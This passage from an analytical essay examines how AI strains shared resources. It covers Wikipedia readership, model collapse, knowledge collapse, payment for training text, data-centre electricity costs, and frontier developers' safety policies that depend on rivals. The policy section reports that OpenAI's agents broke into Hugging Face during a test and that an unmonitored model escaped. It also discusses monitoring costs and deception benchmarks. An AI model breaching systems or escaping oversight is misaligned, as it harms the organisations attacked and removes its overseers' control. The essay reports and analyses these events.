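Wikipedia recruits its editors and donors from among its readers, so losing readers now may mean fewer articles later. Early studies found little sign of either. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) compares twelve language editions before and after ChatGPT's release and reports no significant drop in edits or editors, although page views may have grown less where ChatGPT was available. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) reports that articles resembling ChatGPT's output lost views relative to other articles, but its evidence on edits was inconclusive.

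The staggered release of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, allowed a cleaner test. They joined the default search page in the United States in May 2024 but reached the European Union only in 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) matched about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with their German versions and compared monthly visits from search engines up to December 2024. Visits to the English articles fell 5.45 percent relative to the German ones, and 4.82 percent relative to French ones in a similar sample, a loss of about 100 million visits a month. Only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the effect on American searches was probably larger. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the referral measure.

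The Wikimedia Foundation announced in October 2025 that human page views were about 8 percent lower than in the same months of 2024. In November 2026 the Foundation's *The New Era of Wikimedia Traffic* confirmed that readership was still falling but gave no figure. Scrapers increasingly pose as people, and each improvement in detection removes views that the Foundation had counted as human. It can't correct the older counts because it discards detailed logs to protect readers' privacy. The Foundation also lists causes of the decline other than AI, including short videos, social media and the end of a surge in reading during the pandemic.

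The Wikimedia Foundation's *Global Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the total number of active editors continued to fall, with steep drops in new accounts and in editors of smaller language editions. Two sister projects, the media library Commons and the database Wikidata, gained editors. The Foundation blames AI tools for part of the decline. This is plausible given the lost search visits, but the controlled studies have so far established an effect on reading, not on editing.

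### Model collapse

A web with less human writing and more generated text could also make future models worse. Shumailov and colleagues tested an extreme case in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a new training set, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated this over several generations. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. When each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original text, performance declined only slightly.

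When models are trained on text written by earlier models, rare material disappears first. Suppose one of 100 human documents describes a rare disease. A model learns this frequency exactly and writes 100 new documents, each with a 1 percent chance of describing the disease. The chance that none does is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. If that happens and the next model is trained only on the new documents, it cannot learn about the disease. Even if some of the new documents do describe the disease, it could still be lost when the next model writes its own.

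| Generations of copying | Chance that the disease has disappeared |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 84% |

A subject that half the documents are about will almost certainly survive all ten generations. The models can therefore seem to work well in ordinary use while losing the unusual cases.

This result depends on discarding the human documents. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports experiments in which each model trained on the original data plus everything generated since, and the collapse did not occur. The mathematics is easiest to see with a single average, such as the average length of a document. Let the random error in the first model's estimate have a variance of 1. If each generation replaces the last, every new sample adds another 1, and the tenth model's variance is 10. If the data accumulate, the second batch makes up half the pool, the third a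 third, and so on, so their errors add only the squares of those fractions:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

The tenth model's variance is then 1.55, and no later model's variance exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this result to a wider range of statistical models.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reaches a less reassuring result for a fixed total amount of data. Each synthetic document then displaces a human one, and the mixture performs worse than human data alone unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *Position* (2025) disputes that such results make collapse inevitable. The disagreement is partly about what counts as collapse. Keeping the human data prevents errors from growing without limit, but a model may still do worse than one trained on the same amount of purely human text.

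Developers have little reason to recreate the conditions of the original experiment. They hold copies of the older web, and they filter what they add. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists keeping enough human data in each generation as one way to mitigate model collapse. Many developers also generate training text on purpose. According to Microsoft's technical report on Phi-4 (2024), 40 percent of the model's training mix was synthetic. Phi-4 still outscored GPT-4o, which had produced much of that synthetic text, on tests of graduate-level science and competition mathematics.

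A student model can surpass its teacher because selecting among the teacher's outputs adds information. For example, a developer can run generated code and discard whatever fails its tests. Such checks work less well for facts, and they can't supply last week's election result or the fix for a bug in software released yesterday. Runaway model collapse therefore looks avoidable, but developers still need people or instruments to record new information.

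### An economic model of shared knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens when AI advice gives people less reason to work things out for themselves. In the model, everyone needs both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of their own situation. A doctor, for example, needs to understand a disease and also work out what is wrong with a particular patient. The doctor's effort to understand the patient adds a little to general knowledge, but the doctor gets no reward for that contribution. AI advice about the patient reduces the doctor's effort, so general knowledge grows more slowly.

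General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. Let *X* be the stock of it, measured by how precisely people can predict the things that matter to everyone. If *C* is what people contribute in a period and *D* is how much the world changes, the next period's stock follows from

1/*X*(next) = 1/(*X* + *C*) + *D*

Suppose *D* is 0.5 and *X* is 1. Contributions of 1 keep the stock constant, since 1/2 + 0.5 = 1. If contributions fall to 0.5 and stay there, the stock drops to 0.86 in the next period and eventually settles at 0.78.

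In the full model, contributions then fall further. Knowing about a patient is useless without knowing about diseases, so as the stock of general knowledge shrinks, effort becomes less rewarding and people contribute even less. How far the stock falls depends on how strongly effort responds to the reward. If a 1 percent cut in the reward reduces effort by less than 4 percent, the stock settles at a lower but positive level. If effort responds more strongly, the stock falls to zero from any starting level once AI advice passes a certain accuracy. In both cases, under a mild further assumption, more accurate advice helps people up to a point and harms them beyond it.

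*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that collapse in this model is conditional. The condition is demanding, since a response of 4 means that a 10 percent cut in the reward reduces effort by about a third. Steady posting on Reddit doesn't suggest such a strong response, but the near-disappearance of questions from Stack Overflow fits it better. The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI add some, the stock of general knowledge falls to a positive floor instead of zero.

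The MIT Stone Center, which published the working paper, summarises its policy implication as a temporary moratorium on AI agents followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. The model does not include competing developers. A firm that capped the accuracy of its own agents would presumably lose customers to its competitors, so the cap would have to apply to every developer. Better sharing of human knowledge, by contrast, makes people in the model better off at every level of AI accuracy at which the stock of knowledge survives. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a related model that favours several specialised systems over a single global one for pooling what people know.

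### Paying for new text

Payment can increase the supply of new writing if the money gives people a reason to write. Developers will keep paying only if they can't get the same text for free.

Large developers have mostly bought access to human writing through bilateral licences. In February 2024 Google licensed Reddit's posts for a reported $60 million a year, and OpenAI made an agreement with Stack Overflow a few months later. The fees went to the companies that run the sites, not to the people who wrote the posts, whereas a newspaper can spend a licence fee on reporters.

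A developer that can scrape a site without paying gains from its rivals' fees, which help keep the site running. Reddit accused Anthropic of this kind of free-riding in a 2025 lawsuit. The courts have so far made some kinds of refusal to pay expensive. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle authors' claims over pirated copies, but the judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use. Bilateral licensing also puts start-ups at a disadvantage, since few can afford the licensing fees.

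Developers also hire doctors, lawyers and scientists to write training material. The money reaches the writers, and a developer that doesn't pay gets nothing, but the text stays private. The Wikimedia Foundation worries that experts who can sell their knowledge to AI companies will have less reason to give it to open projects. That would reduce the kind of sharing that always helps in Acemoglu and colleagues' model.

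Wikimedia's paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise, sells fast and reliable data feeds to heavy users. Wikipedia's text is free to reuse, so customers are paying for delivery. Smaller developers can still download the text for free, but so can large ones that would rather not pay. The income supports servers and staff, while the editors remain volunteers. If editors are disappearing because fewer readers visit Wikipedia, the clearer attribution the Wikimedia Foundation wants from other platforms might do more than a higher fee to sustain the supply of articles.

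Under pay-per-crawl, which Cloudflare introduced in 2025, a site owner sets a price per request, and Cloudflare blocks any crawler it recognises whose operator doesn't pay. A crawler that passes for a human reader still gets the page free. The money goes to the site owner, who may or may not share it with contributors. The charge is also hardest on small developers. At a tenth of a cent per page, a billion pages cost $1 million however many customers the developer has, and the established companies collected much of their text before anyone charged for it.

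Collective licensing would replace thousands of negotiations with one. The RSL Collective, founded in 2025, aims to negotiate licences on behalf of websites, as royalty societies do for songwriters. A start-up could sign one contract whose fee rises with its revenue. A developer that refused would lose access to many sites at once and face an opponent with the means to sue. For example, GEMA, the German music society, won a ruling against OpenAI over song lyrics in a Munich court in November 2025.

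Dividing licensing fees among writers is harder than dividing music royalties. A radio station can list the songs it played, but there is no record of which pages shaped a language model's answer, and most people who post on forums don't belong to a society that collects fees for them. Sellers who set a joint price also resemble a cartel, so American courts have supervised the fees of the largest music societies for decades.

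*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) instead proposes a public data trust that would collect text from the web and license it to commercial developers for a percentage of their revenue. A start-up without revenue would owe nothing. The trust could spend its income on the forums and reference works that developers draw on, but it would not be required to. Developers could avoid the fee by crawling the web themselves, so the proposal also relies on regulation and on ways to verify what a model was trained on. Because developers already hold copies of much of the older web, the trust's bargaining power would come mainly from text that people have yet to write.

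## Electricity and chips: when competition for compute is a commons problem

AI developers also compete for compute, the processing power that trains and runs their models. Compute requires specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Both have been scarce, but only electricity poses much of a commons problem.

Chips are owned and sold at a price. When one developer's large order raises that price, its rivals pay more, but the manufacturer gains what they lose and has a reason to make more chips. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, an effect on others that works only through prices, and they don't normally count it as waste. The developer pays at least what the chips cost to make, so in the terms of Hardin's pasture it bears the whole of *c*, not just *c/N*.

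Electricity has a price too, but the price may leave out part of what a new data centre costs everyone else. Utilities and grid operators often spread the cost of new power plants and lines over all their customers, and a place in the queue for a grid connection can cost a developer almost nothing.

### How a data centre raises other people's bills

PJM Interconnection, the largest US grid operator, covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. It pays power plants to be ready when demand peaks, and it buys this readiness, called capacity, in auctions normally held three years ahead. All winning plants in an area get the same price, so a small increase in demand can be expensive. If a region buys 1,000 units at $100 each, and the price must rise to $110 to attract ten more for a new data centre, the data centre pays $1,100 and the region's other customers pay an extra $10,000.

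Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, has estimated how much less each auction would have cost without data centres. The table combines the estimates in its *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) with a preliminary one for the July 2026 auction, which the company's president, Joseph Bowring, gave to Utility Dive. The prices are from the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026).

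| Year of supply | Price per megawatt per day | Total | Part due to data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | no estimate |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion |

Data centres account for $29.4 billion, or 46 percent, of the $63.6 billion total over the last four auctions. The estimates cover all data centres, including those unrelated to AI. PJM (2026) also cautions that the totals overstate what customers pay, because some customers have their own supply or contracts that shield them from the auction price.

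The part attributable to data centres has shrunk since 2025/26, partly because a price cap has held down costs. *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere* (Phillips, 2026) cites a PJM simulation in which the July auction would have cost $29.7 billion without the cap.

Data centres explain only part of the increase. Subtracting their $6.3 billion from the July total leaves about $10 billion, more than four times the cost for 2024/25. In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) blame the design of the auction and errors in PJM's model of the grid. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells its own model of the same market. PJM attributes the capacity shortage to data centres and supply-chain delays.

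Households pay for capacity through their electricity suppliers. The Energy News Beat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?* (2026) reports that New Jersey's utility board called capacity prices "the main driver" of bill increases of $22.67 to $28.02 a month in June 2025. In Maryland, the state's official advocate for ratepayers told the federal regulator that PJM's rules assign Marylanders $2 billion of the cost of transmission lines for data centres, although hardly any of the data centres are in the state.

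Much of the money from higher capacity prices goes to the owners of existing power plants. That part is a transfer, like the profit a chip maker earns in a shortage. It may be unfair to households, but it doesn't by itself make the grid a commons.

Other parts of the bill are closer to a commons problem. According to Utility Dive, about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion in the 2027/28 auction was for data centres not yet built. If those centres are never built, other customers will have paid for capacity that no one needed. Monitoring Analytics objects that this makes those customers "a free source of insurance for data centers". Customers who share the cost of a new power line are in a similar position.

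The spare capacity that protects everyone from blackouts is a common-pool resource. In July the grid operator PJM bought enough capacity for a reserve of 14.4 percent, below the target of 20 percent. High prices had brought in only 525 megawatts (MW) of new or upgraded capacity, against a shortfall of 6,831 MW.

One developer's restraint would have achieved very little. If a developer had cancelled a 500 MW data centre before the auction, PJM would still have been more than 6,000 MW short, and the price would almost certainly have stayed at the cap.

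### Why developers file more requests than they need

Texas's grid operator, ERCOT, had requests for about 474 gigawatts (GW) of new connections in June 2026, roughly 90 percent of them for data centres. POWER Magazine's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026) compares this with the state's record peak demand of 91 GW.

Nobody knows how much of the queue is real. ERCOT's preliminary count found 205 GW far enough along for its first joint study, so more than half of the queue had not reached that stage. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility commission, has said that much of the load will never come. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* reports that under the old rules, a company could join the queue by filling out a form. Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* reports that industry experts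 suspect large users of filing many requests at once and waiting to see which succeeds.

Suppose a developer wants to build one 200 MW data centre, which is worth $100 million to the developer if it gets a grid connection on time. The developer could build at any of several locations, and each connection request has an independent 50 percent chance of success.

| Number of requests | Chance that at least one succeeds | Expected gain from the last request |
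|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $50 million |
| 2 | 75% | $25 million |
| 3 | 87.5% | $12.5 million |
| 4 | 93.8% | $6.3 million |
| 6 | 98.4% | $1.6 million |
| 9 | 99.8% | $0.2 million |

If a request costs $100,000, the developer files nine, although it will use only one. Twenty such developers would file 180 requests for 20 data centres. The extra requests slow down the engineers studying them. These delays lower each request's chance of success, which gives developers more reason to file spares. A developer that filed only one request would halve its chance of building on time and hardly shorten the queue.

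Inflated requests can also mislead the people who plan power plants. PJM had intended to buy about 6,800 MW of emergency supply to cover the shortfall in its July auction. Utilities then lowered their forecasts of demand from large users, and analysts at the bank Jefferies concluded that the purchase could shrink to as little as 630 MW (Howland, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, 2026). Consumer advocates and the market monitor have asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it takes data centres out of the forecast.

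### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the Texas grid and told regulators to hold up new connections until it was complete. ERCOT postponed its first joint study, which included about 300 large data centres. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports that the research firm BNEF estimated the audit could delay 49.8 GW of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion. In September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for the projects. The agency resumed normal reviews on 16 November, before the audit was finished, according to *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026).

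By early December, 95 percent of the more than 400 projects in the audit had answered its questions. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that only six had agreed to let ERCOT publish their individual answers. ERCOT offered to give locations by county instead of exact coordinates, but state regulators will not name the projects that refuse, so a developer risks little by refusing. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium of her own.

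### Deposits and readiness tests

Before the pause, Texas had required developers to post $50,000 per MW to enter the first joint study. For the 200 MW data centre above, that is $10 million per request. If the developer gets the money back, it loses only the interest, about $800,000 for a year at 8 percent. Adding that to the $100,000 filing cost cuts the number of requests worth filing from nine to six.

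A deposit deters extra requests more strongly if the developer forfeits it. The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) describes a draft Texas rule under which a project that withdraws would lose 80 percent of the balance. If the developer loses $8 million on every request it doesn't use, a fourth request adds $6.3 million in expected gains and $7.5 million in expected losses, so the developer files three. But a large forfeit also discourages developers already in the queue from leaving, and the commission may soften the rule for that reason.

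The deposits seem to have filtered out fewer applicants than regulators hoped. Bill Barnes of the power company NRG told state senators in July that money "did not have the culling effect that we thought it was going to." Applicants traded places in the queue, and those with the most capital won. Cliff Pompe of Compass Data Centers testified that speculators had offered his company more than 14 sites totalling over 15 GW, and needed it to pay about $790 million in deposits. He thought some of the sites were physically impossible to build on. Both companies have an interest in the rules, but their accounts are plausible, because a deposit does little to stop a speculator who can find someone else to pay it.

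Readiness tests require evidence that money alone can't buy, such as control of the land and completed engineering studies. The tests can also exclude real projects. Compass filed for a second site near Dallas in May 2024 but missed the first study because the local transmission company had not finished the technical work. Texas law also makes applicants disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state, which should expose duplicates in Texas but not a duplicate filed in Ohio.

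### Separate tariffs

A utility can put large users on their own tariff, with long contracts and minimum payments, so that they pay for capacity they reserve but don't use. In July 2025 Ohio's regulator approved such a tariff for the utility AEP Ohio. It requires new data centres to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85 percent of the power they sign up for. AEP Ohio's list of prospective data centres then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. This is the clearest sign so far that charging for reservations removes speculative requests, but it doesn't show how much the tariff has saved other customers.

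Other regions may follow. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) told grid operators that they appeared to lack adequate rules for large users. PJM's transmission owners and several other grid operators proposed new rules in November, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026).

### Bringing new power

Monitoring Analytics wants data centres to supply their own new generation or wait until there is enough capacity. Those that can't arrange a power plant would buy capacity in a separate auction, under 15-year contracts that put all the cost and risk on the data centre and the generator. This proposal comes closest of the available remedies to making a developer bear the full cost of its decision. It would also remove forecast data-centre demand from the auction that sets everyone else's price.

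In January 2026 the federal government and the governors of the 13 PJM states agreed that data centres should pay for new capacity, through an emergency auction to be held by September. But PJM's plan for the auction would have spread the cost over all customers in each zone. FERC suspended the plan on 29 September, largely because of who would pay. A month later PJM filed a revised version that ties the charges to growth in large users' demand.

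Another option is to connect data centres without new supply, on condition that they lose power first in a shortage. FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for this in October, mainly because it intruded on the states' authority, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026). Texas law already lets utilities cut off new large users in an emergency.

### Industry pledges

Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House in March 2026 to protect consumers from price rises caused by their data centres. The price in that July's auction again reached the cap. Bowring argues that the companies can't keep the pledge under PJM's current rules. Even if a company pays its own bill in full, its demand raises the price for everyone else as long as it is part of the common auction.

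### The spending race

Some critics argue that AI developers' spending on chips and data centres is a collective-action problem. In July 2024 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the risk of spending too little was much greater than the risk of spending too much. If every company reasons this way, all of them may spend more than they would like.

The economist Gordon Tullock's standard model of contests makes the argument precise. Four firms compete for a market worth $100 billion, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. In equilibrium, each spends $18.75 billion for a one-in-four chance, which leaves an expected profit of $6.25 billion. If all four halved their spending, their chances would stay the same and each firm's expected profit would rise to $15.6 billion. But then a firm that raised its spending to $25 billion would have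 a 47 percent chance of winning and an expected profit of $22 billion.

In the model, the spending is pure waste because the prize is the same however much the firms spend. Real data centres serve customers, and building more of them should lower prices or improve service. An agreement to build fewer would then hurt customers, as an agreement to end a price war would.

However, Jeff McDonald, who directs the independent market monitor for ERCOT, told Texas senators in July that major AI providers were raising their prices. If the cause is a shortage of computing capacity, building less capacity would make the shortage worse.

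The rivalry therefore looks better for users than for the firms, provided the firms pay for what they use. Investors who buy too many chips lose their own money, but other electricity customers share the loss if they are tied to 15-year contracts for power plants that the data centres no longer need. The price of a chip also doesn't include any harm to outsiders if the race leaves less time for safety testing, which is one reason some researchers propose limits on compute.

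## Company safety policies that depend on what rivals do

A developer can reach the market sooner by testing a model for less time, releasing it under weaker conditions or cutting some monitoring. Each of these reduces the safety margin. Most large developers have published policies on how much margin they will keep, and several allow a company to keep less if its competitors do.

### How developers spend the margin

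The best evidence on testing time concerns OpenAI. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release, but sometimes only days with newer models. OpenAI revised its safety policy the same month. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes the new process as automated tests supplemented by in-depth reviews. Automated tests are faster, so a shorter test period doesn't have to mean less testing. But they find only what their designers thought to look for, and one GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

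Developers have also released models before publishing a safety report, or without publishing one at all. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, which describes a model's tests and risks, about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

Anthropic keeps an unusually detailed public record of changes to its own rules. Its policy originally sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which become stricter as models become more capable. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes these changes:

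| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full evaluations at least every six months instead of every three | Frequent tests crowded out thorough ones |
| March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests before building models at the current level | Dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and mass misuse is the larger risk |
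| July 2026 | Risk reports may describe models as they stood up to 30 days earlier | Last-minute updates made thorough reports harder to write |

The May 2025 change took effect eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Each reason is plausible, though, and none refers to a competitor. Anthropic has also tightened some rules. In April 2026, for example, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports.

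A company can also weaken its conditions for release by how it interprets them. In February 2026, safety experts claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "high" cybersecurity risk, without safeguards that its own policy required. OpenAI replied that the policy required them only for models that could also work alone for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability. Fortune (2026) returned to the dispute in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, because those agents had reportedly operated independently for days.

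### Who pays for an accident

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that this monitoring requires roughly 20 percent more computing. On the same chips, a 100-day training run would take about 120 days.

Suppose such monitoring costs a developer $200 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. An accident would cost the industry $100 billion, of which the developer responsible would bear $15 billion. Monitoring then saves the industry an expected $1 billion a year, but the developer's share of that saving is $150 million, less than the monitoring costs.

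An accident or a near miss can change that calculation. If the developer concludes that monitoring lowers the chance by two percentage points, its own expected saving rises to $300 million, and it will pay for the monitoring whatever its rivals do. OpenAI's decision fits this pattern. According to The Next Web, the company admitted that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped.

How much an accident at one company hurts its rivals probably depends on the accident's size. If one company's chatbot leaks customer data, its competitors may gain customers. A catastrophe would harm the public and be more likely to bring restrictive laws for all of them. The incidents of 2026 were far from catastrophic, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they had already increased scrutiny of OpenAI and other frontier developers.

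Customers and insurers give developers some reason to be careful for their own sake. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies. A company without cover bears its own losses. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, sells insurance for AI agents that pass an audit. But insurers mostly deal with ordinary failures, such as a chatbot that promises a customer the wrong refund, and do little to make developers bear the cost of a catastrophe.

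The evidence from customers is also mixed. Anthropic advertises its concern for safety and has done well with businesses, but those customers may simply like its coding tools. Safeguards can annoy customers by blocking harmless requests. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic planned to choose the temporary safeguards that changed the customer's experience least, provided they met its safety criteria.

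### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

The earliest clause about rivals is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that late-stage AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. It therefore said it would stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first, and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

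This conditional restraint rewards a rival for being both ahead and careful. The leader could use its lead for testing without worrying that OpenAI would overtake it, and would also gain OpenAI's help. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presents the clause, alongside a cap on shareholders' returns, as one way the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

However, OpenAI itself would have decided whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to success. A company in a tight race has an obvious reason to conclude that its rivals fall short. The charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, because the company thought advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. A rival reading the whole document would probably have expected OpenAI to keep competing until very late.

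OpenAI never publicly invoked the clause. Euronews (2026) reported in April that the company's new statement of principles leaves the promise out.

### Permission to match a careless rival

OpenAI took a nearly opposite approach in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It set itself four conditions in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*:

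- It will confirm that the risks have really changed.
- It will announce the adjustment publicly.
- It will check that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It will still keep its safeguards at a more protective level, presumably meaning more protective than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reports that critics singled out this clause when it appeared. An escape clause can discourage a race to the bottom, although it seems to invite one. In the two-firm prisoner's dilemma in the first section, a firm gains 10 if it alone acts and loses 20 if both firms act. It therefore does better to hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will follow is above one in three.

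OpenAI's conditions include a promise to remain more protective than a careless rival, so the rival would keep some of its advantage. The promise is better for the public if the rival cuts its safeguards anyway, but it makes OpenAI's clause a weaker deterrent.

Matching can also spread mistakes. Suppose each year there is a one-in-ten chance that some developer wrongly concludes that a rival has cut its safeguards, and cuts its own in response. After seven years, the chance that mutual restraint has survived is below 50 percent. OpenAI reduces this danger by waiting for a rival's public release, which is easier to verify than what the rival does in private.

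Google DeepMind (2025) described security against the theft of AI models as "a collective-action problem", because one company's defences are worth much less to society if others don't adopt them. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company warned that its adoption of the measures "may depend on" whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It didn't say how many would have to, or what it would do if they didn't. Version 3.0, published in September 2025, no longer included this warning. In version 3.1, published in April 2026, the company still argued that certain measures protect society only if every relevant organisation provides similar protection. A rival can't tell from this argument whether Google DeepMind would keep its own safeguards if others abandoned theirs.

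Meta's framework of February 2025 depends on rivals less openly. Meta planned to stop developing a model if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe that Meta could not otherwise prevent. On a natural reading, a model no longer meets that condition once a competitor has released an equally dangerous one. The plan to stop would then no longer apply, even if Meta had not changed its framework.

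In August 2025 xAI adopted some numerical limits that don't depend on what rivals do. One requires a model's rate of lying to be below 50% on MASK, a test that pressures models to be dishonest. A model could lie in almost half of the test cases and still meet this limit.

Whether a developer's safeguards still matter when a rival has none depends on the danger. A criminal who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one capable model without safeguards, so removing them from a second, similar model may add little risk. Safeguards against accidents inside a company still help when a rival has none. If each developer that doesn't monitor its models has an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster is 19 percent with two such developers and 10 percent with one. If one of the two starts monitoring, it therefore removes almost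 half of the risk. If OpenAI kept to its condition about overall risk, it would not give up monitoring just because a rival had.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

When Anthropic (2023) introduced its safety policy, it committed to pause training or delay releases whenever its safety measures were inadequate for its models' capabilities. To avoid a "race to the bottom", it said it would not treat a dangerous model as acceptable just because other companies' models were dangerous too. It said it might loosen these limits in an extreme emergency, such as if a rogue state's reckless AI development threatened an imminent global catastrophe.

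A rival could expect this kind of restraint to continue no matter what the rival did. That expectation would reassure the rival in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma the rival could easily exploit the restraint.

By May 2025, a broader exception in a footnote to the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the total risk would then be small. It promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would also acknowledge how dangerous AI systems had become, including its own, and press the US government for regulation. The condition was looser than OpenAI's because Anthropic could act on a forecast of what a rival was about to build.

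Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause alone in version 3.0 of its safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. In the current version, Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

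The policy now separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. An appendix in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.0, contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. The commitment ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
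- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will try to match it, but not necessarily delay anything.

Under Anthropic's commitment to delay when ahead, the size of its lead limits its safety work. Suppose it is eight months ahead and regards a lead of more than two months as significant. If its rivals keep their present pace, it can pause for six months. If they work 50% faster, it can pause for only four. Rivals that speed up therefore reduce the time Anthropic spends on safety as well as their own.

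The commitment to match careful competitors suits an assurance game, because a developer that takes strong precautions can expect Anthropic to do the same. But the commitment applies only if Anthropic has evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model is careful, so a single careless or secretive competitor releases Anthropic from it. The appendix therefore doesn't require Anthropic to delay when the race is close and one developer is careless, which is the situation in which people worry most about a race.

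Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it was free to pause in any circumstances, and had been since February. In the July version of the policy, the company added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but a rival can't count on it to do so.

The commitments to delay also apply only to models that Anthropic defines as highly capable. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, probably because AI is automating the research. For less capable models, Anthropic has to meet weaker standards whatever its rivals do. For example, it has to keep its existing protections against misuse for biological weapons.

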